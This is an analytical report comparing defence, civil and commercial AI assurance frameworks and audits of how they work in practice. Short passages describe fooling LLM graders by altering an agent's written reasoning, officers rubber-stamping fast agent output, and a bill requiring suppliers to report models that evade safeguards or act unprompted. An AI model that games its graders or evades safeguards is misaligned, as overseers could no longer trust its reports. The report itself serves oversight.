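Several agents working together can fail even when each does its job properly, and testing each agent separately cannot reveal such a failure. Suppose one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans reconnaissance. Each plan may be sound, but the combined plan won't work if each assumes a different location for the troops.

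Human approval is a weaker safeguard if an agent produces recommendations faster than an officer can read them. A high approval rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that the officer has stopped checking. Richard and colleagues suggest recording how often officers reject recommendations and why. A unit could also occasionally insert an obviously bad recommendation to see whether anyone notices.

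#### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that public testing methods can't support a broad claim that an agent is safe for command and control. They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. A team could limit the agent to one role, measure how much its results vary between runs, and have a separate program check important actions against written rules. For example, the program could block any order to move the unit protecting the main force until the commander approves it. The check works however the agent reached its decision, but only if someone has thought of the dangerous action and written a rule for it.

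Testers can use another language model to grade the agent's steps, which is cheaper than asking experts. But Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rate of such graders by up to 90%. They would use these graders to explore and sort results, but not to certify a system.

They also want test evidence to have an expiry condition and an owner. An army might decide that results lapse after 60 days, or as soon as anyone connects a new tool, and name an officer who must switch the agent off if nobody has renewed the results. These requirements fit poorly with a process that ends when the system passes its operational trial.

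The paper's argument is mostly theoretical. Richard and colleagues interviewed about a dozen experts but ran no experiments, and secret programmes may have better methods than the public documents describe. Still, the problem with memory follows directly from how these agents work, and a programme with no plan for it should not rely on old test results.

### A bill to make suppliers report problems

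Much of the evidence about an agent will appear only after deployment, and the supplier may learn of a fault from another customer first. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill from Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would require suppliers to pass on such information (Vincent, October 2026). It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some other conditions.

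These companies would have to tell the Pentagon about their security measures, who can access their models' weights (the trained values that make a model work), and any past cases of a model evading safeguards or acting unprompted. They would have to report serious security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and major vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

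Under a 30-day deployment target, a model could be in use for two months before its supplier's next certification, so the seven-day rule is probably more important. But the company decides when a problem becomes "material", which weakens the rule. The bill also concentrates on security and misbehaviour, so a supplier could comply without reporting how often its model gets a summary wrong. A small company whose model is part of a larger contractor's product might fall below the threshold.

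The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill by early December. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

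## How do these frameworks compare with civil and commercial standards?

Most government AI is used outside national security and is governed by other rules. Those rules have different purposes, so a direct comparison can mislead. Like the defence rules, the British and American civil rules apply to officials who use AI. The EU's AI Act also applies to companies that sell AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. AI companies' own safety frameworks address a few catastrophic risks.

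The first table covers the rules that governments set for their own officials. The US civil rules are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The UK civil rules are spread over many guidance documents, including those that Yorke analysed in *Beyond accuracy* (2026).

| | UK defence | US defence | UK civil | US civil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
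| Legal force | Binding policy inside the ministry | Directives and manuals, which officials can often waive, and some statutes | Mostly guidance, alongside equality and data-protection law | Binding on agencies, with waivers |
| Trigger | Almost any AI for a specific defence need | Varies: autonomous weapons, operational tests or "major" systems | A public body uses AI; more checks at higher risk | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety |
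| Safety tests | Performance targets, separate verification data, tests at the edge of the domain and outside it | Withheld test data, realistic trials, attacks on the model | Tests before use and after changes; each body picks its measures | Tests before use that reflect real-world outcomes |
| Explainability | Teams work out what users need to understand; explanations are only recommended | Staff must understand the technology; no general duty to explain single outputs | Public records describe how many tools work | Operators need training to interpret outputs |
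| Bias | Teams check data, algorithms and models for harmful bias | Minimise unintended bias; buy "objective" models | Equality law bars discrimination | Assess effects on civil rights and plan to reduce unlawful discrimination |
| Independent review | A separate team verifies the model; riskier uses need more senior approval | Military test agencies; senior officials for autonomous weapons | Internal approval, sometimes by an ethics board | Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI |
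| Public disclosure | Summary of yearly statements | Little; some reports go to Congress | Transparency records | Yearly inventory and summaries of waivers |
| Redress | Signposted avenues where AI may affect well-being | No general route | People can contest some automated decisions | Human review and appeal, where appropriate |
| Change or withdrawal | Retest after updates; withdraw a system that leaves acceptable bounds | Programmes set their own criteria for new trials | Guidance on retesting and pausing | Reassess after significant changes; stop using AI that doesn't comply |

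The second table uses the same rows as the first to cover the AI Act and voluntary standards. The AI Act entries follow the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI companies' safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law, with fines | Voluntary | Voluntary, but customers can demand a certificate | Company policy, with some legal duties behind it |
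| Trigger | Listed sensitive uses; safety parts of regulated products | An organisation chooses to use it | An organisation chooses which activities to include | A model approaches a dangerous capability |
| Safety tests | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Recommends tests before and during use | The organisation defines and documents its tests | Tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards |
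| Explainability | Users must be able to interpret outputs; people can ask for reasons for some decisions | Recommended | Information for users | Usually none |
| Bias | Examine data for harmful or unlawful bias and reduce it | Recommends managing systemic, statistical and human bias | Assess effects on people and groups | Usually none |
| Independent review | Outside assessment for some systems; makers assess most listed uses themselves | Recommends assessors who did not build the system | Internal audits; an outside audit for a certificate | Varies by company |
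| Public disclosure | Public database, with exceptions | None required | None required | The framework, and reports on major models |
| Redress | Complaints to a regulator; reasons for some decisions | Recommends a way to appeal | A way to report harm | Usually none |
| Change or withdrawal | New assessment after substantial changes; users suspend risky systems; regulators can order a recall | Recommends plans for switching systems off | Procedures for changes and for correcting failures | New tests for more capable models; stronger safeguards or a delayed release |

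### Europe's strictest rules do not apply yet

The AI Act has the most demanding entries in either table, but the EU postponed its high-risk rules, which were due on 2 August 2026. The amendment that gave companies and public bodies more time took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for the listed sensitive uses as 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028.

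One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

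The British army must keep separate verification data for a truck detector, while a European welfare office doesn't yet have to meet the Act's testing rules for a system that helps decide who gets benefits.

### Where civil rules go further

The civil rules do more to protect people affected by governments' use of AI. Under M-25-21, someone harmed by an AI-enabled decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The AI Act will require many organisations to tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system, and will require most public bodies to assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

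The rules on waivers also differ. A civil agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if complying would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must justify each waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days, confirm every year that it is still valid and publish a summary. The January 2026 strategy sets none of these conditions for the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. Small pilots at civil agencies, however, are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them.

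The AI Act also has a rule that would be useful in defence. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote face-recognition system before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in 20, and their mistakes are independent, only one false match in 400 gets past both. The real rate would be higher because a close resemblance can fool both reviewers, but the second check should still help. Governments can drop the rule for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The British defence directive doesn't set a number of reviewers, so a single analyst could be the only check on the vehicle detector.

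The Act also addresses the conflict between privacy and testing for unfair bias. The original text let makers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only if other data would not work and they deleted the sensitive data afterwards. Orrick notes that the July amendment extended the legal basis for such processing. The published defence rules give teams less specific guidance on this.

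The American civil rules are weaker than they were in 2024. Covington's *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) reports that OMB dropped requirements to assess AI's effect on equity, mitigate algorithmic discrimination, notify people harmed by a decision, and let people opt out. The national-security framework lost its checks on demographic error rates in June 2026, so both sets of American rules have weakened.

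### Where defence rules are stricter

Defence rules are stricter about whether a system works and who approves it. The British directive covers almost any AI built for a defence need, whereas M-25-21's minimum practices apply only to high-impact uses.

Civil testers can also work with less access to the model. If an agency can't obtain a model's code or data, OMB lets it query the service and observe the answers, or give test data to the supplier and receive the results. Under the Pentagon's manual, by contrast, some test images are kept hidden from developers, and testers must attack the model. The AI Act covers the same threats by requiring makers to protect high-risk systems against poisoned data and deceptive inputs, but it largely lets them choose the tests.

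Civil and defence frameworks take opposite approaches to who should approve risk. For civil agencies, OMB wants trained officials to accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level" to avoid bottlenecks. The British defence directive sends the highest risks to the second permanent secretary or a minister, and an autonomous weapon in the United States normally needs senior approval twice. Senior approval makes sense for weapons, though a senior official who knows little about AI may catch no more mistakes than a junior one who understands the test report.

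M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they can't adequately reduce its risks. The British directive goes further, because weak evidence about a system can be enough to rule it out.

### What voluntary standards and company frameworks add

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) gives organisations a common method and vocabulary. It divides the work into governing, mapping the context, measuring risks and managing them. It treats safety, explainability and fairness as traits of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as security and privacy, and leaves each organisation to decide how much of each it needs. A defence team could use the framework to plan an assurance case, but it sets no pass marks.

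The framework is under revision. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Tests for poor performance on snow should be unaffected, but the guidance on unfair bias may be cut or changed.

ISO/IEC 42001 is more formal because an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. To be certified, the organisation needs an AI policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a way to correct failures. Like NATO's planned certificate, ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers process and is weak evidence about any one product. It also doesn't bring a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because only the official European standards do.

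Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are mainly for organisations to use on themselves. The same is true of AI companies' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In these, a company lists capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards needed for a model that has them.

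The companies' method of fixing a threshold and a response before testing would suit defence well. A programme could decide in advance that the unit will stop using the detector if analysts reject fewer than 17 in 20 false marks. But a company can rewrite its own framework, and outside evaluators see only what it agrees to show them.

Governments have begun to give the frameworks some legal backing. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission offers a code of practice as a way to comply. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not requested standards in this area as of October 2026, so following the code brings no presumption of compliance.

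### Systems that move between regimes

The AI Act excludes systems "where and in so far" as people sell or use them exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion follows the use rather than the owner, so a private contractor working for an army is outside the Act too. The AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the official statement of reasons, explains how this works for systems with more than one use. Face recognition is a good example:

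- An army buys a system made for airports. The army's use is exempt, even if it changes nothing.
- A company sells one system to both armies and police forces. The company must comply with the Act, but the army's use remains exempt.
- An army lends the police a system built only for military checkpoints. The Act applies for as long as the police use it, and they must make sure that it complies.

Lending a military system to the police is the hardest of these cases in practice. The police would need records of the training data, accuracy figures and an assessment that the army never had to produce, and some of the material may be classified. The Act lets authorities temporarily approve a system for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life, before its assessment is complete. This would help after an earthquake but not with routine policing. An army that expects to lend its systems should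 therefore collect the evidence that civil use requires from the start.

The army benefits when a supplier sells the same product to civilian and military buyers because, once the high-risk rules apply, the product will come with instructions that state its accuracy, its known weaknesses and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. A supplier that wants to avoid this work can make a version only for the military, so the exemption may leave armies with less information about the products built for them.

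Some missions are hard to classify as military or civilian. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether face recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would count as military use under the draft Act. The recital in the final Act lists humanitarian purposes among those the Act covers, so an army that uses face recognition to hand out food probably has to comply. Peacekeeping is still unclear, because the same soldiers may guard a food queue and search for gunmen on the same day.

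In the United States, whether civil or national-security rules apply to an AI tool depends mostly on the information system it is part of. The civil rules, set out in OMB memorandum M-25-21, do not cover AI that is a component of a national-security system. Intelligence agencies are entirely exempt from the memorandum's high-impact rules, but the Pentagon is not. If a military hospital uses AI to help diagnose soldiers on an ordinary medical network, the civil rules apply, although the Pentagon doesn't have to list the tool in the public inventory. A personnel office that moved its hiring software onto a classified network could take it outside those rules without changing the software. Commenters on the previous civil rules had warned OMB that agencies could use the broad definition of a national-security system to exempt systems.

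### Do civil rules specify better tests?

The British defence directive sets no pass marks, and Yorke found that civil rules rarely do either. She studied 37 documents current in late October 2026, 19 from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions. They ranged from the AI Act to a security policy for staff at Britain's welfare department.

For each passage that set out a requirement or expectation, Yorke recorded who had to meet it, how binding it was and what would happen if they failed. She sorted the passages by function: deciding whether to use AI, running it, coordinating with others, and being accountable for it. Within each function, she separated rules and procedures from resources such as staff and money. She grouped the resulting 4,375 entries, some of which covered the same passage, into 37 themes. AI assistants helped with the coding, and Yorke checked every entry. She doesn't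 report testing whether a second person would code the passages the same way, so the themes partly reflect her judgment.

Both sets of documents call for organisations to test AI before use, monitor it and have people review its output when the stakes are high. The UK documents mostly make public bodies responsible for checking their own use of AI, while the EU ones give suppliers more of the testing. Both leave organisations to choose important measures and thresholds. One UK testing framework gives an example threshold: reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. A tool with 42 acceptable outputs in a sample of 50 would pass, although the true share could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

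#### The same accuracy, different answers

Before analysing the documents, Yorke ran an experiment to find out what they should cover. She had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics. She compared eight reasonable ways of setting up the task, such as with and without worked examples, and checked the model's answers against labels from human coders.

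The eight set-ups were almost equally accurate, from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. Across five runs with nothing changed, 5.4% of questions changed label at least once. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label but it differed from the human coders' label, so agreement between set-ups did not prove that a label was correct.

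When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the accuracy of her standard set-up rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed. A supplier could similarly make a detector look better by removing "ambiguous" images from the test. None of the passages Yorke examined specifically addresses this practice.

She also applied a common safeguard, sending any answer with a low confidence score to a person. With the same cut-off, the share of answers sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. An intelligence agency that sorted 10,000 messages a day could therefore send its analysts 90 or 4,100, depending on a technical choice its managers might never hear about. Part of this range comes from how Yorke extracted the scores. In some set-ups, the software read the score before the model had reached its final answer, a mistake an agency could easily make too.

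The experiment used one task and a model that has since been replaced by much better ones, so the percentages won't apply to current systems. The broad results also varied less than the individual labels, with the same five topics most common in every set-up. That would reassure someone studying parliamentary trends but would not help an analyst who needs to find one particular message.

### A trial of third-party assurance

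Few of the regimes in the tables require an external review. Kim and colleagues built a prototype for such reviews. The assessor interviews the people who should be responsible for each stage of the system's life, using a chart of their responsibilities and prepared questions. The assessor also examines the data, models and test results, scores the system against a table of good practice, and writes a report with recommendations.

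The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems, one that tags business documents in a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the process is sound, works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. The process needs to be flexible, and its timing matters because faults are usually cheaper to fix early.

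This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The people who designed the process also ran both trials, and the six experts gave opinions on it without running a full review themselves. Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that better processes lead to better systems, which would take a much longer study.

A defence ministry could adopt most of the process by hiring assessors with security clearances. They could interview the detector's developers, analysts and commanders, and might find that each group assumed another was checking whether snow affected its results. But the prototype also covers the communities that a system affects. Assessors can interview people who applied for housing, but they could not realistically ask drivers in enemy territory how often an army has mistaken their lorries for tanks.

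### Should national security be exempt?

The official legal argument for the EU exclusion is that the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act recital adds that international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force, and it also cites the operational needs of security work as a practical reason. Some rights that apply in civilian settings would make no sense in war, since an army cannot notify an enemy gunner that AI helped to find him or offer him an appeal.

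International law is only a partial substitute, though. It governs whom an army may attack and what precautions it must take, but it doesn't specify how many images a detector needs in its test set. It also offers little guidance when an intelligence agency uses AI to sort job applications.

Critics object to the breadth of the exclusion. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a commentary published on Verfassungsblog, argues that it conflicts with earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could narrow it. The commentary also warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. A government that wants to use face recognition at a protest could try to avoid the Act by calling it a matter of national security. A broader objection is that a mistaken strike does more harm than a mistaken tax bill, yet the victim is less likely to get an explanation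 and outsiders are less likely to find the fault.

The need for secrecy justifies omitting some checks much more than others. The detector's error rates by terrain should stay secret because they would show an enemy where to hide. But publishing the number of waivers granted or systems refused would reveal very little, and outsiders with security clearance can review test results without publishing anything. Time pressure may make a second reviewer impractical when a missile is 40 seconds away, but not when officers have been planning a strike since the previous day.

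Redress is harder to reconcile with secrecy. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal offers a partial model. It hears complaints about the intelligence agencies and can examine secret evidence that the complainant never sees. A similar body could check whether AI had wrongly put someone on a watch list. It could do much less for a foreign lorry driver, so the army would have to look for mistakes in such cases itself.

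## Do the frameworks work in practice?

An assurance framework can go wrong in four ways. The rules may leave out something important, teams may not follow the rules, officials may ignore what the teams find, or systems may fail as often as they would without assurance. Avoiding one of these problems is weak evidence that a framework avoids the others. For example, a team may run the desert test that the rules require for the vehicle detector, but an official who has already promised the detector to a brigade may approve it whatever the result.

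Most public evidence is about whether the rules are complete and whether anyone follows them. There is much less on whether assurance changes decisions, and almost none on whether it prevents failures.

### Are the rules complete?

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) looks for gaps in the rules of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. It takes an imaginary programme through the rules and notes where the team would have to guess. The imaginary system combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals, and recommends targets to a human operator. For comparison, the paper applies the same rules to an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights. If the rules had been equally vague for both, the fault would have been in the pathway generally, not in how it handles AI.

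They rated the guidance in five areas. "Explicit" means that it gives a direct instruction, role, trigger or content requirement. "Partial" means that it is relevant but too vague for teams to apply consistently, and "absent" means that there is nothing useful. The targeting system got these ratings:

| Area | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | No minimum content on the origin of training data, the quality of labels or the data needed for retraining |
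| Testing | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in separate CDAO guidance |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Maintenance | Partial | Few triggers for retraining or thresholds for drift |
| Human oversight | Partial | No standard review points or decision criteria |

The same guidance on data, testing and security was generally adequate for the flight planner, so the gaps in those areas come from the AI. If those gaps leave no record of which data and model went into a release, investigators may be unable to tell after a bad strike whether an attacker exploited the software, poisoned the training data or tampered with the model. The team may also be unable to return to a version it knows is sound.

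Testing got the best rating only because Lugo and Davis counted the CDAO's supplementary guidance. A team that doesn't know about this guidance might fall back on methods for ordinary software, which assume much more predictable behaviour. However, Lugo and Davis's list of governing documents, compiled in November 2025, doesn't include the Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational tests of AI. That manual sets requirements, so good testing may depend less on optional advice than they suggest.

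The author with experience of defence buying did all the coding, so there is no measure of how often a second analyst would agree with the ratings. The study also covers only the planning phase and no real programmes. A capable programme manager could fill every gap herself, but another might fill them differently.

Cockburn and Farrow examined the British defence directive in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026). According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they reviewed the directive's requirements and found eight areas of practical difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, human-AI interaction and ethics. They concluded that the directive is a sound foundation but needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Like Lugo and Davis, they analysed documents, so their paper is evidence about the rules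 but not about how teams behave.

CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes, for example, that the directive requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but nobody has yet turned this duty into concrete contract terms. A unit could therefore be required to monitor its detector but have no right to the information it needs from the supplier.

### Does the Pentagon follow its own policy?

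GAO's October 2026 audit is the best public evidence on this question. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon: the five military services, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Each answered questions about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition or agentic AI.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the answers GAO collected between June and August 2025. Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. The answers about the systems themselves were less reassuring. Four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets, and four said their offices had not identified operational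 risks. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, but the other three didn't know.

GAO warned that the results don't apply to the whole department. Ten systems are less than 3% of the 378 uses the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, and each organisation answered for only one system. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. CDAO officials also thought the real number of uses was probably higher than 378, and the Pentagon can't check compliance for systems it hasn't counted. The survey also came before the January 2026 strategy, so it can't show the effects of the push for speed.

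#### Three people in ten posts

The evidence about staffing is firmer because it doesn't depend on a sample. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports this figure. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the other seven during the office's reorganisation.

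Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) also reports GAO's finding that the council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, the Air Force was building its own oversight system and had trouble finding out what other parts of the Pentagon did. GAO also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 implementation pathway were still unfinished by April 2026.

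Some teams could not fully follow the policy. The Marine Corps told GAO that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the riskiest work presumably happens. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. The Pentagon could solve the Marines' problem by installing the tools on classified networks, but solving the Air Force's problem depends on what suppliers will agree to in a contract.

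GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's role and meeting schedule and address its shortage of Responsible AI staff. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. GAO had previously told the Pentagon to define and identify its AI workforce, but by September 2025 the department had sent no further information on its progress.

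Both new recommendations should help the Pentagon follow its policy, but following them would not show whether the policy works. A council that meets every month could still approve a poor test plan. The Pentagon may also be slow to learn from its AI purchases. In a separate review, its officials told GAO that department policy did not require them to collect lessons from them, such as which contract terms on testing had worked.

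### What did the cuts to operational testing do?

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the realistic trials that the military services run on new weapons. Congress created it in 1983, after lawmakers grew frustrated at knowing so little about whether expensive weapons worked. According to CBS News, no weapon system can legally go into full production without the office's sign-off.

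In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to stop any work that was redundant or that the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the number of authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell as well, from 265 to 173, according to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from critics in Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). (Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the office removed 90 programmes, but 265 minus 90 is 175, so the letter's version is more plausible.)

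The office went from about two programmes for each authorised civilian post to nearly six. The list of programmes got shorter partly because the office had fewer staff, but employees told GAO that the Pentagon had also cancelled or merged some programmes and that the office had decided others no longer needed oversight.

GAO's June 2026 audit of the cuts drew on staffing data, documents and interviews. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, work outside their expertise, or both, and gaps emerged in fields such as electronic warfare. The order also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that manages the Pentagon's raw test data, and staff could not use its central database for about two months. They also had less access to secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

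Fast-track weapons programmes get especially little attention. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026, even though it had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work. GAO also warned that the services might use fast-track programmes to avoid operational testing. If the army built the detector into a fast-track armoured vehicle, probably nobody at DOT&E would read the test plan.

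Hegseth argued that much of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office continued its mission to ensure adequate testing. However, the congressional critics note that by May 2026 the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts.

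The audit is good evidence that the office can oversee less than before, but weaker evidence that more faulty weapons will reach troops. The warning about faulty weapons came from the office's remaining staff, who know the work best but have an interest in getting their colleagues back. The audit also covers weapons in general, many of which contain no AI.

A count of known faults wouldn't show whether the frameworks work, because fewer people are now looking for faults. Outsiders also have less information, because all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. According to the critics' letter, the Pentagon had by August addressed none of the 13 recommendations in GAO's December 2025 report on weapons testing.

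### How far has Britain got?

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 progress report, which found a severe shortage of qualified staff, also gives some evidence about whether organisations follow the directive. Over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and several had updated internal policies. A minority said they were not yet using AI. But the ministry acknowledged that turning high-level policy into usable guidance for particular systems "remains an ongoing task", which fits Cockburn and Farrow's conclusion.

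*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) gives a more independent account, drawing on 15 interviews with people in government and industry between August and October 2025. Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in defence, but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". One thought assurance was generally done well in national security. The intelligence agencies had adopted AI early, when few outside firms offered assurance, and they already had the skills to build their own processes. The armed forces are much larger and have fewer specialists and less secure computing.

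Karner and colleagues also explain why hiring outside assurance firms isn't enough for the armed forces. These firms often can't see the training data or learn how a unit will use the system. No certification scheme shows which firms are good, and staff who buy AI may not know what evidence to ask for. Some officials assume that every system the government buys has already been through assurance. If the supplier assumes the army has handled it, nobody checks whether the detector works in snow.

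The study's interviews were few and anonymous, and one aim of the research was to lay the groundwork for a plan to expand the assurance market. Some interviewees came from firms that could benefit from that plan. The study is therefore more useful on why organisations don't buy assurance than on whether the available assurance is any good.

Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported from a freedom-of-information request that the ministry leaves individual staff to check information that AI generates for such documents. This doesn't necessarily breach the directive, which excludes office assistants whose output carries little risk. But a made-up fact in a policy paper could do real harm, and without central records the ministry would find it hard to tell how many papers a faulty assistant had affected.

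### Does assurance change decisions?

The public evidence described so far includes no military AI system that officials stopped, delayed or restricted because of an assurance finding. The closest case is MITRE's hospital robot, which its developers redesigned after an early analysis found serious hazards. The redesign was probably valuable, but it happened in a pilot.

There may be cases that were never made public. An army has good reason not to announce that its detector fails on bare ground. A team that finds a serious fault early may drop the project before anyone has to refuse it. Testing may also lead to a smaller change, such as an extra month of training or a rule against use in the desert. Still, without public cases, outsiders can't tell a careful process from one that approves everything.

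At a meeting of the UK Ministry of Defence's outside advisers on AI ethics, one suggestion was to publish case studies of how the ministry has applied its principles, including the trade-offs and who made the decisions (*Minutes of 11th EAP meeting*, 2025). These would be most convincing if some described a system that the ministry delayed or gave up, because a collection of successes would look the same whether or not the assurance had any effect.

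A ministry could also measure the effect of approvals privately by comparing what each programme requested with what the approving official granted. If officials approved 200 requests in a row without adding any conditions, either the programmes were very good or the approvals were adding little.

### Does assurance reduce failures?

None of these audits and studies compares how often systems fail with and without thorough assurance. Such a comparison would be hard to make even with access to secret records. Suppose 10% of lightly assured systems have a serious failure in a year, and thorough assurance halves that to 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of systems needed in each group is approximately:

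n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.05, this comes to about 430 systems in each group, or 860 in all. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI in total, so a one-year study of all of them could easily miss the benefit. A simple comparison could also mislead, as with the laboratories' maturity scores, because the most dangerous systems tend to get the most scrutiny.

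Individual checks are easier to study than whole frameworks. For example, an army could introduce background-swap tests in half its detector programmes, chosen at random, a year before the rest, and count the serious faults each group finds before deployment. This would show whether the tests find faults that other checks miss, as they must if they are to help prevent failures in the field.

### Too slow or too weak?

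Many officials think the main problem with assurance is delay. Kapusta and colleagues write that uncertainty over testing, assurance and requirements has slowed the adoption of many potential AI systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) announced a letter in which defence leaders stressed the importance of adopting AI faster than adversaries. One of Karner and colleagues' interviewees said that people in defence see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem", and value it less than delivery. Another complained that buying models the same way as tanks would produce one model a decade.

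Others think assurance is too weak for the systems governments want to use. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), a critique from the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) also calls for stronger limits. In the United States, the congressional critics want Hegseth to reverse the cuts at DOT&E.

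Assurance in the same office can be both too slow and too weak. Suppose an agency has three assessors who each review one system a month, and five new systems arrive every month. After a year, 24 systems are waiting and the newest will wait about eight months, so programme managers will reasonably say that assurance is too slow. If the agency then exempts two of every five new systems from review, the queue stops growing, but critics will reasonably say that assurance is too weak. Two more assessors would stop the queue growing without any exemptions.

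Clearer rules could also help with both problems. If a detector team knows at the start what records it must keep, it won't spend three months reconstructing them before approval, and reviewers will have better evidence. The British ministry reports that its directive has helped teams proceed with more confidence, though it hasn't published figures for the time saved.

Some trade-offs would remain even with good rules and enough staff. An army that receives a new detector in April can't test it in real northern snow until winter. It can wait, use the detector only where it has been tested, or accept the risk of using it elsewhere. If the army is already fighting in the north and its analysts are overwhelmed, accepting the risk may be the right choice, provided the commander knows that nobody has measured the detector's miss rate there.

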